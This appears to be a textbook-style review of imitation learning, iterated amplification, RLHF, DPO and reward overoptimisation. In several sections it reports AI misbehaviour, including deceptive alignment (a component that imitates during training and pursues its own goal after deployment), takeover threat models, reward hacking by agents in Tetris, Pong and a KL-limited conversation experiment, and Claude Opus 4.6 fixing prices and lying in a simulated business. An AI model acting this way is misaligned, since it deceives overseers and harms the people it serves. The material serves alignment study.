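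In the next step, distillation, developers train the model to give the joint answer directly, without the subquestions. In the following round, the person can ask copies of the improved model about pineapples as one part of a larger question, such as how much cold storage Denmark needs for imported fruit. The developers then train the model on the answer to the larger question, and the cycle repeats. At the start, the model answers at random, so the person answers easy questions unaided and the model learns from those answers.

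*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the term *imitative amplification* for the version in which the model learns by imitation. Leike and colleagues preferred recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI help to judge outcomes. To save human effort, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines the answers. With three subquestions per question, ten rounds correspond to a tree with 59,049 questions at the bottom. If all goes well, the final model approximates the work of an enormous team of copies of the person. The model can at best match what it imitates in each round, but what it imitates improves from one round to the next.

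This works only if people can split hard questions into easier ones and combine the answers. The contractor who has never heard of the problem with blanks has no reason to ask whether any customer numbers are blank, and extra copies of the model won't help if nobody asks that question. Splitting may also fail when the solution depends on seeing the problem as a whole. The model also has to learn from questions varied enough to include all the subquestions that come up.

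The method also requires that errors do not accumulate. In a simple model from *CRISP* (2026), each of L reasoning steps has an independent probability p of ruining the final answer, so the answer is right with probability (1 − p)^L. Splitting a question into three subquestions, and each of those into three more, for four levels of subquestions, gives 121 questions including the original. If an error in any of them ruins the result, a 1% error rate per question leaves about a 30% chance of a correct answer. Distillation can add new errors in every round. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models compound mistakes in this way when they split a problem badly or get one part wrong, and that longer reasoning then makes their answers worse.

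Checking can counteract this. If the person asks three copies each subquestion and takes the majority answer, an error rate of 1% falls to 0.03%, provided the errors are independent. But copies of one model share misconceptions that a vote will not remove. Training can also make reasoning more robust. On tasks with known answers, such as finding routes through a network, the method in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) made a measure of error growth three to eight times smaller.

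Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five artificial tasks. One was to find the shortest distance between two points in a network. Another was to work out where an item in a set of 64 ends up after the same shuffle is applied up to 64 times. This problem splits easily because 64 shuffles are 32 shuffles followed by another 32. The model learned all five almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It used tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, compared with the tens of millions of correct answers used in ordinary training.

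In these experiments, a hand-written program split the questions instead of a person. The training cycle can therefore work without correct answers to the main questions when the decomposition is sound. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier decompositions people would produce.

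## Whether imitating humans keeps a more capable model safe

Hubinger and colleagues hope that models that imitate people can help align more capable ones. The imitators must be safe, capable enough to do the job, and still safe if developers train them further to improve their performance. These are separate questions, and several researchers who think faithful imitators are safe expect systems that learn mainly by reinforcement to be unsafe.

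### Why an imitator would not take over

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced model trained only to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. In the scenario they consider, the model first gains total control over humanity, which no human has ever done. It then causes or allows extinction, which very few people in that position would accept. A model that did both would be easy to tell apart from any human, whereas training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people. Cohen and Hutter therefore think that anyone who predicts such a catastrophe should have to justify every step leading to it.

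Their claim is only about extinction. Even if it is true, a model could still write the contractor's faulty query or lie as often as its demonstrators do.

A low training loss doesn't completely rule out inhuman behaviour. Suppose a policy acts exactly like its demonstrators, except that once in a million decisions it does something no human would do. Its average loss rises by about 0.000001, which developers would never notice, yet over a million decisions it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once. Nearly all random slips would be harmless, because taking over the world requires a long series of well-chosen actions. Imitation would end in catastrophe only if something selected the slips so that they formed such a series.

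Cohen and Hutter address six counter-arguments, most of which propose a candidate for that something. In the *attention director* argument, which they take from a 2008 post by Yudkowsky, good prediction requires a component that selects what to think about, and this component might seize resources in order to predict better. In Christiano's *Cartesian demon* argument (2016), the model gives weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data, and it reproduces the well-timed "mistakes" it expects from them. Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler hypothesis, without the beings, explains the same data. In Gwern Branwen's *character destiny* argument (2022), a model comes to treat its text as the origin story of a superintelligence and continues the story. But a human author could describe a takeover only in outline, because no human knows how to carry one out.

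In his *simplicity of optimality* argument (2019), David Krueger observes that "accomplish X" is often a simpler rule than "accomplish X as a human would". A model might learn the simpler rule, and the surest way to accomplish almost anything is to control everything that could interfere. Cohen and Hutter answer that the model has to fit all of its data, most of which is recognisably human. A rule that predicts human behaviour except in a few situations, where it predicts optimal behaviour, is more complicated than the same rule without the exception. The data also contains no examples of people taking over the world to ensure they finish a task, so even very careful human work looks nothing like optimal behaviour of that kind.

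The *rational subroutine* argument comes from a remark Yudkowsky made in 2023. According to the argument, a model that can simulate a person choosing means to an end must contain the ability to choose means to an end. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, the part of the model with this ability then discovers that gaining control over humans is the best means to its ends, and it takes control.

They make two objections. The first is that people plan fairly well but a little lazily, so a model can predict them without the kind of planning that would use every resource in reach. The second, more basic objection is that a planning routine takes in a goal, a list of possible actions and an account of their effects, and only returns a plan. Suppose it works out which emails to send and which payments to make to manufacture computers. No computers get made unless something sends the emails and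 makes the payments, and nothing in the argument shows that any part of the model would do so.

This second objection needs care with today's agents, because developers connect them to email accounts and other tools, so their outputs do take effect. Even so, the plan an agent outputs should be the one the imitated person would have carried out. Whether the objection holds then depends on the original claim that the imitation is faithful.

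Evan Hubinger and others described *deceptive alignment* in a 2019 paper. Suppose training produces a network containing a component with its own goal. The component believes that it is part of a program on a computer, that its answers during training determine how the program changes, and that its answers after training will affect the world. It therefore imitates people perfectly during training, so that training does not change it, and pursues its goal once the model is in use. Until then, the network gives the same answers as an honest imitator, so the loss cannot be used to tell them apart. Hubinger and others said only that this might happen, and according to Cohen and Hutter, the examples in that paper were all reinforcement learners. They restate the argument for imitators before answering it.

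They first doubt that the component would come to hold those beliefs. Training favours a component for helping with the current prediction. It needs to know about people to do this, but it doesn't need a theory of how its own activity affects the world outside the computer, and it has never observed such an effect. A component that treats the computation as its entire world would help equally well and would be simpler. Cohen and Hutter answer the attention director argument in the same way.

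They also doubt that the scheming component would survive. To pass as human, the network must contain another part that works out what a person would do. During training, the scheming component only approves that part's answers, and a fixed "yes" would work as well. They expect training to repurpose the component's parameters for something more useful, such as spotting exceptions. The component can't easily prevent this. If it approves the human answer, it can't control how the update changes it. If it gives a different answer, it scores worse and training changes it more.

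Cohen and Hutter hedge this last reply because it depends on the network's design. The same parameters might both imitate and scheme, so training could not simply remove the scheming. They still expect the scheming function to decay from disuse, just as a network that had learned to identify musicians from recordings would lose that skill if its developers then trained it only on pictures. The paper reports no experiments, so it does not show how fast or how completely this happens in real networks.

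### What people would do with the power

When Cohen and Hutter's paper first circulated in 2024, Matthew Barnett agreed with its conclusion on the Effective Altruism Forum but called its reasoning weak. He argued that no human has ever controlled humanity because no human has ever been able to, so there is "zero data" on what a person would do if they suddenly had that power. Barnett thought imitators were probably safe because they were unlikely to become powerful enough to take control, but he thought it unwise to rely on their weakness in the long run.

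Vasco Grilo, who had posted the paper, replied that most people don't want that much power. He argued that someone with $10 million has little reason to take risks to reach $10 trillion, and that a good imitator would share this attitude. He added that it would acquire power gradually, as people do, and that many other imitators would limit what it could do. Barnett answered that people acquire power slowly because they have no faster way. He expected that at least 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could get and keep it.

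Barnett's objection weakens the argument much more for takeover than for extinction. The fact that no human has taken over the world is weak evidence about a model with far greater abilities than any human. But extinction also requires a willingness to let everyone die, and Barnett himself was "pretty confident" that the vast majority of people lack it. So the argument still gives some reason to expect that a very powerful imitator would not kill everyone.

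Geoffrey Miller objected in the same discussion that some people do want mass death, including certain religious extremists and radical environmentalists, and that somebody could train a model to imitate them. Grilo replied that such groups can't afford to train the most powerful models. That reply only covers models trained on extremists alone. A model pretrained on the whole internet has learned to predict extremists along with everyone else, and which author it imitates depends on the prompt and on later training. So we can't infer from the decency of most people how such a model will behave when a prompt makes an unusual author likely.

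The paper's conclusion also applies only to imitators. Cohen and Hutter contrast these with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they do consider a threat to human survival, and they suggest that regulators treat the two differently. The conclusion doesn't cover today's leading language models. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), which Cohen and Hutter wrote with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describes all of these models as reinforcement learning agents with a penalty for moving away from an imitative base model, and argues that this penalty can fail to keep them safe.

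### When reinforcement learning takes over

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that imitation has made language models fairly safe so far. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he asks how an AI that achieves something difficult chose the right actions, since random actions would almost certainly have failed. One possible answer is that the model learned to imitate what people do in similar circumstances. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which a system has preferences about the future and searches for actions that will satisfy them.

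A model that imitates humans picks up their habits and attitudes along with their skills. Kindness in internet text is seldom the first step of a plot, so a model that continues such text will seldom be plotting either. A consequentialist system doesn't acquire human attitudes this way. It learns about people as it learns about anything else in its surroundings, and it treats them well only if that serves its objective.

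Byrnes attributes about 99% of a language model's competence to imitation, and illustrates this with numbers that he admits are partly made up. A model with random parameters might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a certain difficult proof. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1%, and training on human or AI feedback might raise it to 1%. Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can mark might then raise it to 30%. Pretraining would therefore account for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten between the first figure and the last, or 95%.

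This way of counting is a poor guide to whether a model's good behaviour will last. If further training raised the chance that a model cheats from 1% to 99%, that would be only about two factors of ten, even though the model's character would have changed completely. Byrnes does not claim otherwise. He describes pretraining as leaving a mixture of sincere kindness, a small amount of kindness that would turn to treachery given the opportunity, and a lot of incoherent or bad-tempered behaviour. Training on human feedback removes most of the incoherent behaviour but doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of kindness, so their ratio stays the same. Training on graded tasks then selects for whatever succeeds, and he expects the treacherous share to grow.

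The proportions come from a diagram that Byrnes calls oversimplified. He supports them with a theoretical argument and with reports from heavy users that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier models. Some of that cheating came from faulty training tasks that rewarded cheating, and developers can fix those tasks. He is unsure whether this kind of training could ever make models more competent without making their character worse.

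*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, argues that we should expect AI systems far beyond human ability to be ruthless unless researchers discover how to prevent it. It predicts that either language models will keep relying on imitation, never get far beyond what people have written, and be overtaken by another kind of AI, or somebody will find a way to take them much further by giving them the full power of consequentialism. It expects ruthlessness in both cases. A system given the objective "it's bad to lie", for instance, tends to end up with "it's bad to get caught lying". The paper cites the reinforcement learning agents of the 2010s, which regularly exploited loopholes in their objectives. One that played Tetris paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing.

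A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that reinforcement learning now makes up a growing share of training, so older evidence that pretraining supplies most of a model's ability may be out of date. The commenter also argued that an agent built on human imitation might acquire human goals and keep them as it became more capable, since people pursue goals over many years and most are not ruthless. The last objection was that people invented writing and science, so a model that failed to invent anything comparable would be imitating people badly, which would not be a flaw in imitation itself.

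Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore, to see whether they develop new sciences as humanity did. He thinks a model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but not the process by which Joe changes during that month. To make progress in the box, the models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate, but if they kept what worked, they would be selecting ideas by their consequences. Over the centuries, this consequentialist selection would dilute everything they had learned from human text.

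Another commenter was more hopeful, and thought it more than 50% likely that developers could preserve a decent character by training for it early and maintaining it afterwards. On this view, developers can select for both honesty and results as the model keeps learning, and the outcome depends on how well they can detect dishonesty.

The mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 are relevant to the first half of Byrnes's either/or. A model that solves open problems has gone beyond what people had written, though not nearly as far as inventing whole sciences unaided. If reinforcement learning made this possible, his argument implies that the model's character should have become worse. But he doesn't say how much reinforcement learning it takes to cause that change, so he would not be refuted if the model behaved well.

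Cole Wyeth's *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* (2025) draws the opposite practical conclusion, that researchers should pursue faithful imitation more seriously. To serve someone's values, an AI must have a detailed model of that person and care about what the model contains. Wyeth thinks the caring is surprisingly hard to get right by other methods, whereas an imitator only has to run its model of the person, who already cares. Faster computers would make the imitator more useful, since a faithful copy of a safety researcher that worked many times faster than the original would be superhuman in effect. But Wyeth requires the copy to keep acting as the person would in new circumstances, over long periods and while it continues to learn. Byrnes thinks language models can't meet that last condition.

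### A character nobody has seen

Developers already train their assistants to have a particular character, and some hope it will last as the models become more capable. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out a theory of how this training works, based on experience at Anthropic. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional heroes and robots. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt.

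The theory explains some puzzling experimental results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people, presumably because someone who sabotages code is likely to be malicious in other ways. When they changed the prompts to ask for insecure code, the model did not begin to express such desires, because it was now following instructions. Marks and colleagues also cite work in which researchers found an internal feature that controlled such changes in GPT-4o. This feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text.

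If this is right, a modest amount of training can establish a broad trait, which could help keep a model honest in situations its developers did not foresee. The same effect makes reinforcement learning a concern, because rewarding a model for cheating on programming tasks may select a character who cheats elsewhere.

No text describes how a real superintelligent assistant behaves, which is an obvious problem for relying on imitation beyond human ability. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) accepts the persona theory for the sake of argument and concludes that it will fail once models pass that level. Suppose a robot running Claude, Anthropic's model, is making coffee and a baby is in the way. A kind persona probably won't suggest kicking the baby aside, and if the idea does come up, the persona will reject it after considering the result. Both steps depend on concepts that the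 model learned from human text. A superintelligence would face choices involving concepts that no human has ever had. The post illustrates this with made-up words, asking what a virtuous Claude would think of "plorking" humanity's "greenge".

The model would have to extrapolate, and the post argues that it would do so differently from people. Human values develop through a long interaction between what people learn about the world and what they want from it. Large amounts of reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics would shape a persona through a different process with its own biases, so there is little reason to expect the persona to reach the values people would if they became far more intelligent in a way they endorsed.

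There is a small precedent for extrapolating a character. *llms roleplay characters* points out that the first proper chatbot had no examples of its own persona to learn from. The base model had to infer what sort of person is always cheerful and helpful and never embarrasses the company, and the result was something like a customer service agent. But its training data presumably included a great deal of text by and about such people.

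One reply to *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* disputes that a model would have to invent a new character. On this view, its abilities would increase gradually, so it would never suddenly notice that it was superintelligent and start predicting what a superintelligence would do. The motives that training had reinforced would mostly persist. The danger is that the persona was never sincere and the model will stop displaying virtue once it is powerful enough not to need human approval. Another reply points out that people who enhanced their own intelligence would also have no example of a kind superintelligence to copy, so the problem is not unique to language models, though that does not make the persona any safer.

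Marks and colleagues propose to supply some of the missing examples. They worry that an assistant that learns it is an AI will draw on the AIs in its training text, many of which, like HAL 9000, are villains. When researchers began a response for Claude Opus 4 with words about concealing a secret goal, the model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips, a cliché of stories about AI takeover. Developers can add stories about admirable AIs with traits that are rare in fiction, such as being comfortable with being switched off. According to Marks and colleagues, Tice and others found that more descriptions of well-behaved AIs in pretraining improved the assistant's behavior, while more descriptions of malign AIs worsened it. Such text therefore affects current models, but stories by human writers about a superintelligence can convey only its attitudes, not how those attitudes apply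 to choices the writers can't understand.

The persona also may not account for everything a model does. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the underlying network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only to achieve them. Such a network would resemble the deceptive component that Cohen and Hutter consider unlikely in a pure imitator. In a simulation where it had to run a business for maximum profit, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. Some human managers do the same, so we can't tell from this behaviour alone whether the persona or something else was pursuing the profit.

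Another reply to *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* suggests first building AIs that do safety research at roughly human level. Their personas could draw on plenty of human examples, and they could work on aligning more capable systems. This avoids having to extrapolate a superintelligent character at the start. However, the AIs would have to be good enough to solve a problem that people have not solved, and any reinforcement learning that made them that capable could change the character that was the reason to trust them.

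## How a model learns from human comparisons

A demonstration requires somebody who can do the task. Nobody could show a simulated one-legged robot how to do a backflip, because the human body is too different from the robot's, and it is hard to write a formula that rewards backflips and nothing else. But almost anyone can watch two short clips of the robot and say which looks more like a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used 900 such comparisons, collected in under an hour, to teach the robot to do backflips.

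The system ran three processes at once. In the first, a robot moved around its simulated world while a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to earn more predicted reward. In the second, a person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. In the third, a reward model learned to predict these choices and supplied the predicted reward for the first process. The reward model could score everything the robot did, so people had to judge less than 1% of its behavior.

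Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than numerical scores. On the robot tasks, reward models also learned much better from comparisons than from scores, even when a program supplied both without error. On Atari video games, neither method was consistently better. Agents trained on human comparisons never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to compare.

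### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test. The contractors wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts. They also ranked the model's answers, four to nine at a time, to train the reward model, which used about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so it is much faster than comparing each pair separately. The final stage, reinforcement learning, used another 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

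The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, the rate of invented information fell from 41% with GPT-3 to 21% with InstructGPT.

Contractors who supplied training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who supplied none agreed 77.3% of the time. We can't infer from these rates alone how often people are right. If each contractor independently picked the better answer with the same probability, 72.6% agreement would imply that they were right about 84% of the time, but contractors who all overlook the blank customer numbers agree perfectly and are all wrong. The contractors also had to guess what the people who wrote the prompts wanted.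 Ouyang and colleagues therefore claim only to have aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

### From choices to a reward

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. To connect these numbers with people's choices, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

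The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. If two answers have the same reward, people should choose each half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, people should choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Only differences count, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer doesn't change the probabilities.

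Training adjusts the reward model to lower this loss:

loss(r) = average over all comparisons of −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model scores the careful query 1 point above the faulty one. Each comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the annotator chose the careful query and 1.31 if the annotator chose the faulty one. If 80% of annotators choose the careful query, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is ln(80/20), or about 1.39.

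The gap therefore measures how consistently people choose one answer over another, which can differ from how much better that answer is. For example, suppose 95% of annotators prefer a query without a spelling mistake in its comments to one with a mistake, but only 60% prefer a query that works to one that returns no customers. The spelling mistake produces a gap of 2.94 and the missing customers a gap of 0.41, even though the missing customers matter far more to the shop.

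The Bradley-Terry model also implies that people almost never choose the worse answer when the other is much better. But people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. This assumption accounts for random mistakes but not for errors that most annotators share.

Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by contractors in the group left out. The second figure is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other, so the models had learned more than the tastes of particular people.

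### Optimising against the reward, with a penalty

Developers then train the policy to earn a high reward, minus the penalty for moving away from its starting point, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning:

J(π) = average of r(y) over the policy's answers − β · KL(π ‖ start).

The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still presents this objective as typical of RLHF. In practice, the policy writes answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward usually comes at the end of an answer, while the penalty applies to each token.

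For each prompt, the policy that maximises this objective is

π*(y) = start(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of start(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, solve the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β · ln( π*(y) / start(y) ) + β · ln Z.

Putting this expression into the objective gives

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

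The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy can do better.

Suppose two answers are equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 1. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e², or about 7.4, so the probabilities become 88% and 12%. With β at 0.1, it multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the higher-scoring answer ends above 99.99%. If the judge mistakenly scores the worse answer higher by the same margin, that answer gains exactly as much. *GARDO* (2025) notes that in image generators, too, the optimal policy favours the worse of two samples when the learned reward ranks them the wrong way round.

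The starting probabilities also matter. If the careful query starts with a probability of 1%, a reward advantage of 1 raises that to only about 7% when β is 0.5, but to 99.6% when β is 0.1. A developer who wants to correct an entrenched mistake may therefore need a low β, but a low β also gives a wrong reward the most influence.

When the starting probabilities are equal, the final odds are the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/β. If 80% of annotators choose the careful query, a β of 1 gives it a probability of 80%, as a perfect clone would if 80% of contractors wrote it. A β of 0.1 raises the odds to about a million to one. Preference training with a low β can therefore turn a majority into near-certainty, whether or not the majority is right, just as sampling at a low temperature does for a clone.

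### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the expression for the reward given above to remove the separate reward model. Any policy that gives every answer some probability is optimal for some reward, and its probabilities show which reward that is, apart from the term containing Z. Nobody can compute Z in practice because it is a sum over all possible answers. But both answers to a prompt share the same Z, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards:

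r(A) − r(B) = β · ln( π*(A) / start(A) ) − β · ln( π*(B) / start(B) ).

Z has cancelled out. Putting this difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

loss(π) = average of −ln σ( β · ln[π(preferred) / start(preferred)] − β · ln[π(rejected) / start(rejected)] ).

At the start of training, the policy equals the starting policy, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, on every comparison. Training then raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It gives the most weight to pairs that the policy's implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order. Training without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

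With DPO, developers can train on a fixed set of comparisons without having to sample new answers during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as existing methods, including RLHF with PPO, at controlling sentiment, summarising text and responding in dialogue. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in theory, but with limited data they can produce different policies.

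DPO does not correct wrong comparisons, and they enter the loss in the same way as right ones. Rafailov and colleagues want a model to learn about a misconception that half of people believe without stating it as true in half of its answers. This depends on annotators rejecting the misconception when they compare answers.

### Overoptimisation

A policy's score from the reward model can keep rising while its answers get worse. Measuring this takes many judgements of true quality, which are expensive to collect from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its "gold" score as the true quality of an answer and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these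 labels, optimised policies against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

One way to optimise was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This needs no further training of the policy. Its KL divergence from ordinary sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0 for one answer and about 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score closely followed

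R(d) = d · (a − b · d),

where a describes the initial gain and b describes how quickly the gain reverses.

For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which means keeping the best of about 147 answers. At d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the result is no better than a single random answer. Gao and colleagues tested nothing that extreme, but they proposed the formula from data on up to 1,000 answers and then used it to predict results for up to 60,000.

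For reinforcement learning, the formula was

R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d),

with different values of a and b. It probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep gain. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. The same KL divergence can therefore mean very different amounts of optimisation, depending on the method.

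Random noise in the proxy explains part of the shortfall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer with a proxy score 2 points above average would then have an expected true score only 1 point above average, because answers with high proxy scores tend to have noise that raised their scores. But the expected true score would keep rising with the proxy score, so this kind of noise can't explain why the true score eventually falls.

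Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in the comparisons, so the reward model learned to favour length. Optimisation would then produce answers far longer than any in that data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

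Fresh comparisons of the policy's latest answers can correct this. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, agents playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and the rallies went on indefinitely. Under simplifying assumptions, the formula for reinforcement learning implies that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with fresh comparisons in each, adds b · d · ln k to the final gold score.

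Larger reward models and more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) presents a theory in which the largest achievable gain grows roughly as √min(K, ln M), where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, ln M is about 12.6, so raising K much above that brings little or no extra benefit and risks overoptimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the limit set by the data by only about 41%.

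Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve fitted the results closely, and it still fitted well when random noise had reversed about a third of the labels. They have not yet tested the law on human preferences or on policies they actually train.

DPO and related methods also overoptimise, even though they don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's answers, and found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fitted the results well.

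In all the experiments with a gold model, Gao and colleagues treated its score as correct by definition. They therefore measured how far a reward model departs from its labels, without testing how well those labels match what people want. They acknowledge that a human judge may choose an answer that only appears to be what the judge wants, which would add a second source of overoptimisation.

### How much the penalty helps

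In their reinforcement learning experiments, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any distance from the starting policy, the penalty did not raise the gold score. They warned that this result might depend heavily on their settings.

Later results suggest that whether the penalty helps depends on both the reward model and the details of training. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty, while policies trained on a reward model that had been trained to be pessimistic did better without it.

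*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examined periodically replacing the starting policy in the penalty with the current one. In theory, k rounds of this training have the same optimum as one round with β divided by k. In experiments, the two approaches reached similar reward model scores, but true reward was significantly higher with the replacements. Two policies with similar reward model scores can therefore differ in true quality because of how they were trained.

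The penalty can't correct the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a faulty reward by restricting how far the policy moves. The paper also reports that some recent large training runs have dropped the penalty. One of those runs used a reward based on fixed rules, so its success doesn't show that developers can safely drop the penalty when the reward comes from a model of human preferences.

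### Why a capable agent might get around it

Cohen and colleagues argue that even a fairly strict penalty may fail to restrain an advanced agent. The penalty is based on the agent's KL divergence from a starting policy, which only approximates the people it imitates. Suppose people never take some action, but the starting policy gives it a probability of one in a million. An agent that always takes the action then has a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, from the starting policy, although its divergence from the people is infinite. If the action earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty, the agent will take it.

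Their theorem explains why an imitator might give such actions any probability. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could describe how people behave, and gives shorter programs more weight. Any program that fits the data so far can be altered so that, once a certain event has happened, it does whatever earns nearly the most reward. If that event has never happened, the two programs have made the same predictions, so past data can't distinguish them, and the altered program has less weight only because it is longer.

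If describing the exception takes 20 bits, the altered program has about a millionth of the original's weight. After the event happens, an agent can follow the exception for as long as it likes and incur a total penalty of only about 20 bits, or 13.9 in the units used above. The penalty is small when the event and the reward are simple, because the exception then takes few bits to describe.

More demonstrations help only by making it harder to find a simple event that has never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly, and compare it to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after training on enormous datasets. The theorem is most worrying if the agent can get close to the maximum reward only by something like taking control of the process that assigns it, and is clever enough to work this out.

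The researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model that had only been pretrained. An agent based on Mixtral played a teacher, and an unmodified copy played a student. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, depending on how positive a small sentiment model rated it. Instead of penalizing KL divergence from Mixtral, the researchers strictly limited the agent's total divergence over each 256-token conversation. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

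The agents learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral 0.5. Because empty turns are short, many of them fit into one conversation. Agents with a limit of 20 switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more empty turns, so continuing them added very little divergence.

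A limit of 10 is enough to make an agent always do something that the imitator would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just said "I didn't want to bother you". GPT-3.5 judged unmodified Mixtral's conversations better than those of the agents with a limit of 10 about 85% of the time, and better than those of the agents with a limit of 20 about 89% of the time. When conversations were longer but the total limit was the same, the agents were silent for at least as large a share of the time, although the average divergence per token was lower. Developers who watch only the average could therefore miss a large change in behaviour.

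The experiment shows that an agent can move a real imitator into simple, inhuman behaviour with little penalty. It doesn't show that dangerous strategies are equally simple, or that agents will find them. The theorem's ideal imitator is also impossible to build, though Cohen and colleagues think the failure of such a careful reasoner should make us wary of systems that come closer to it.

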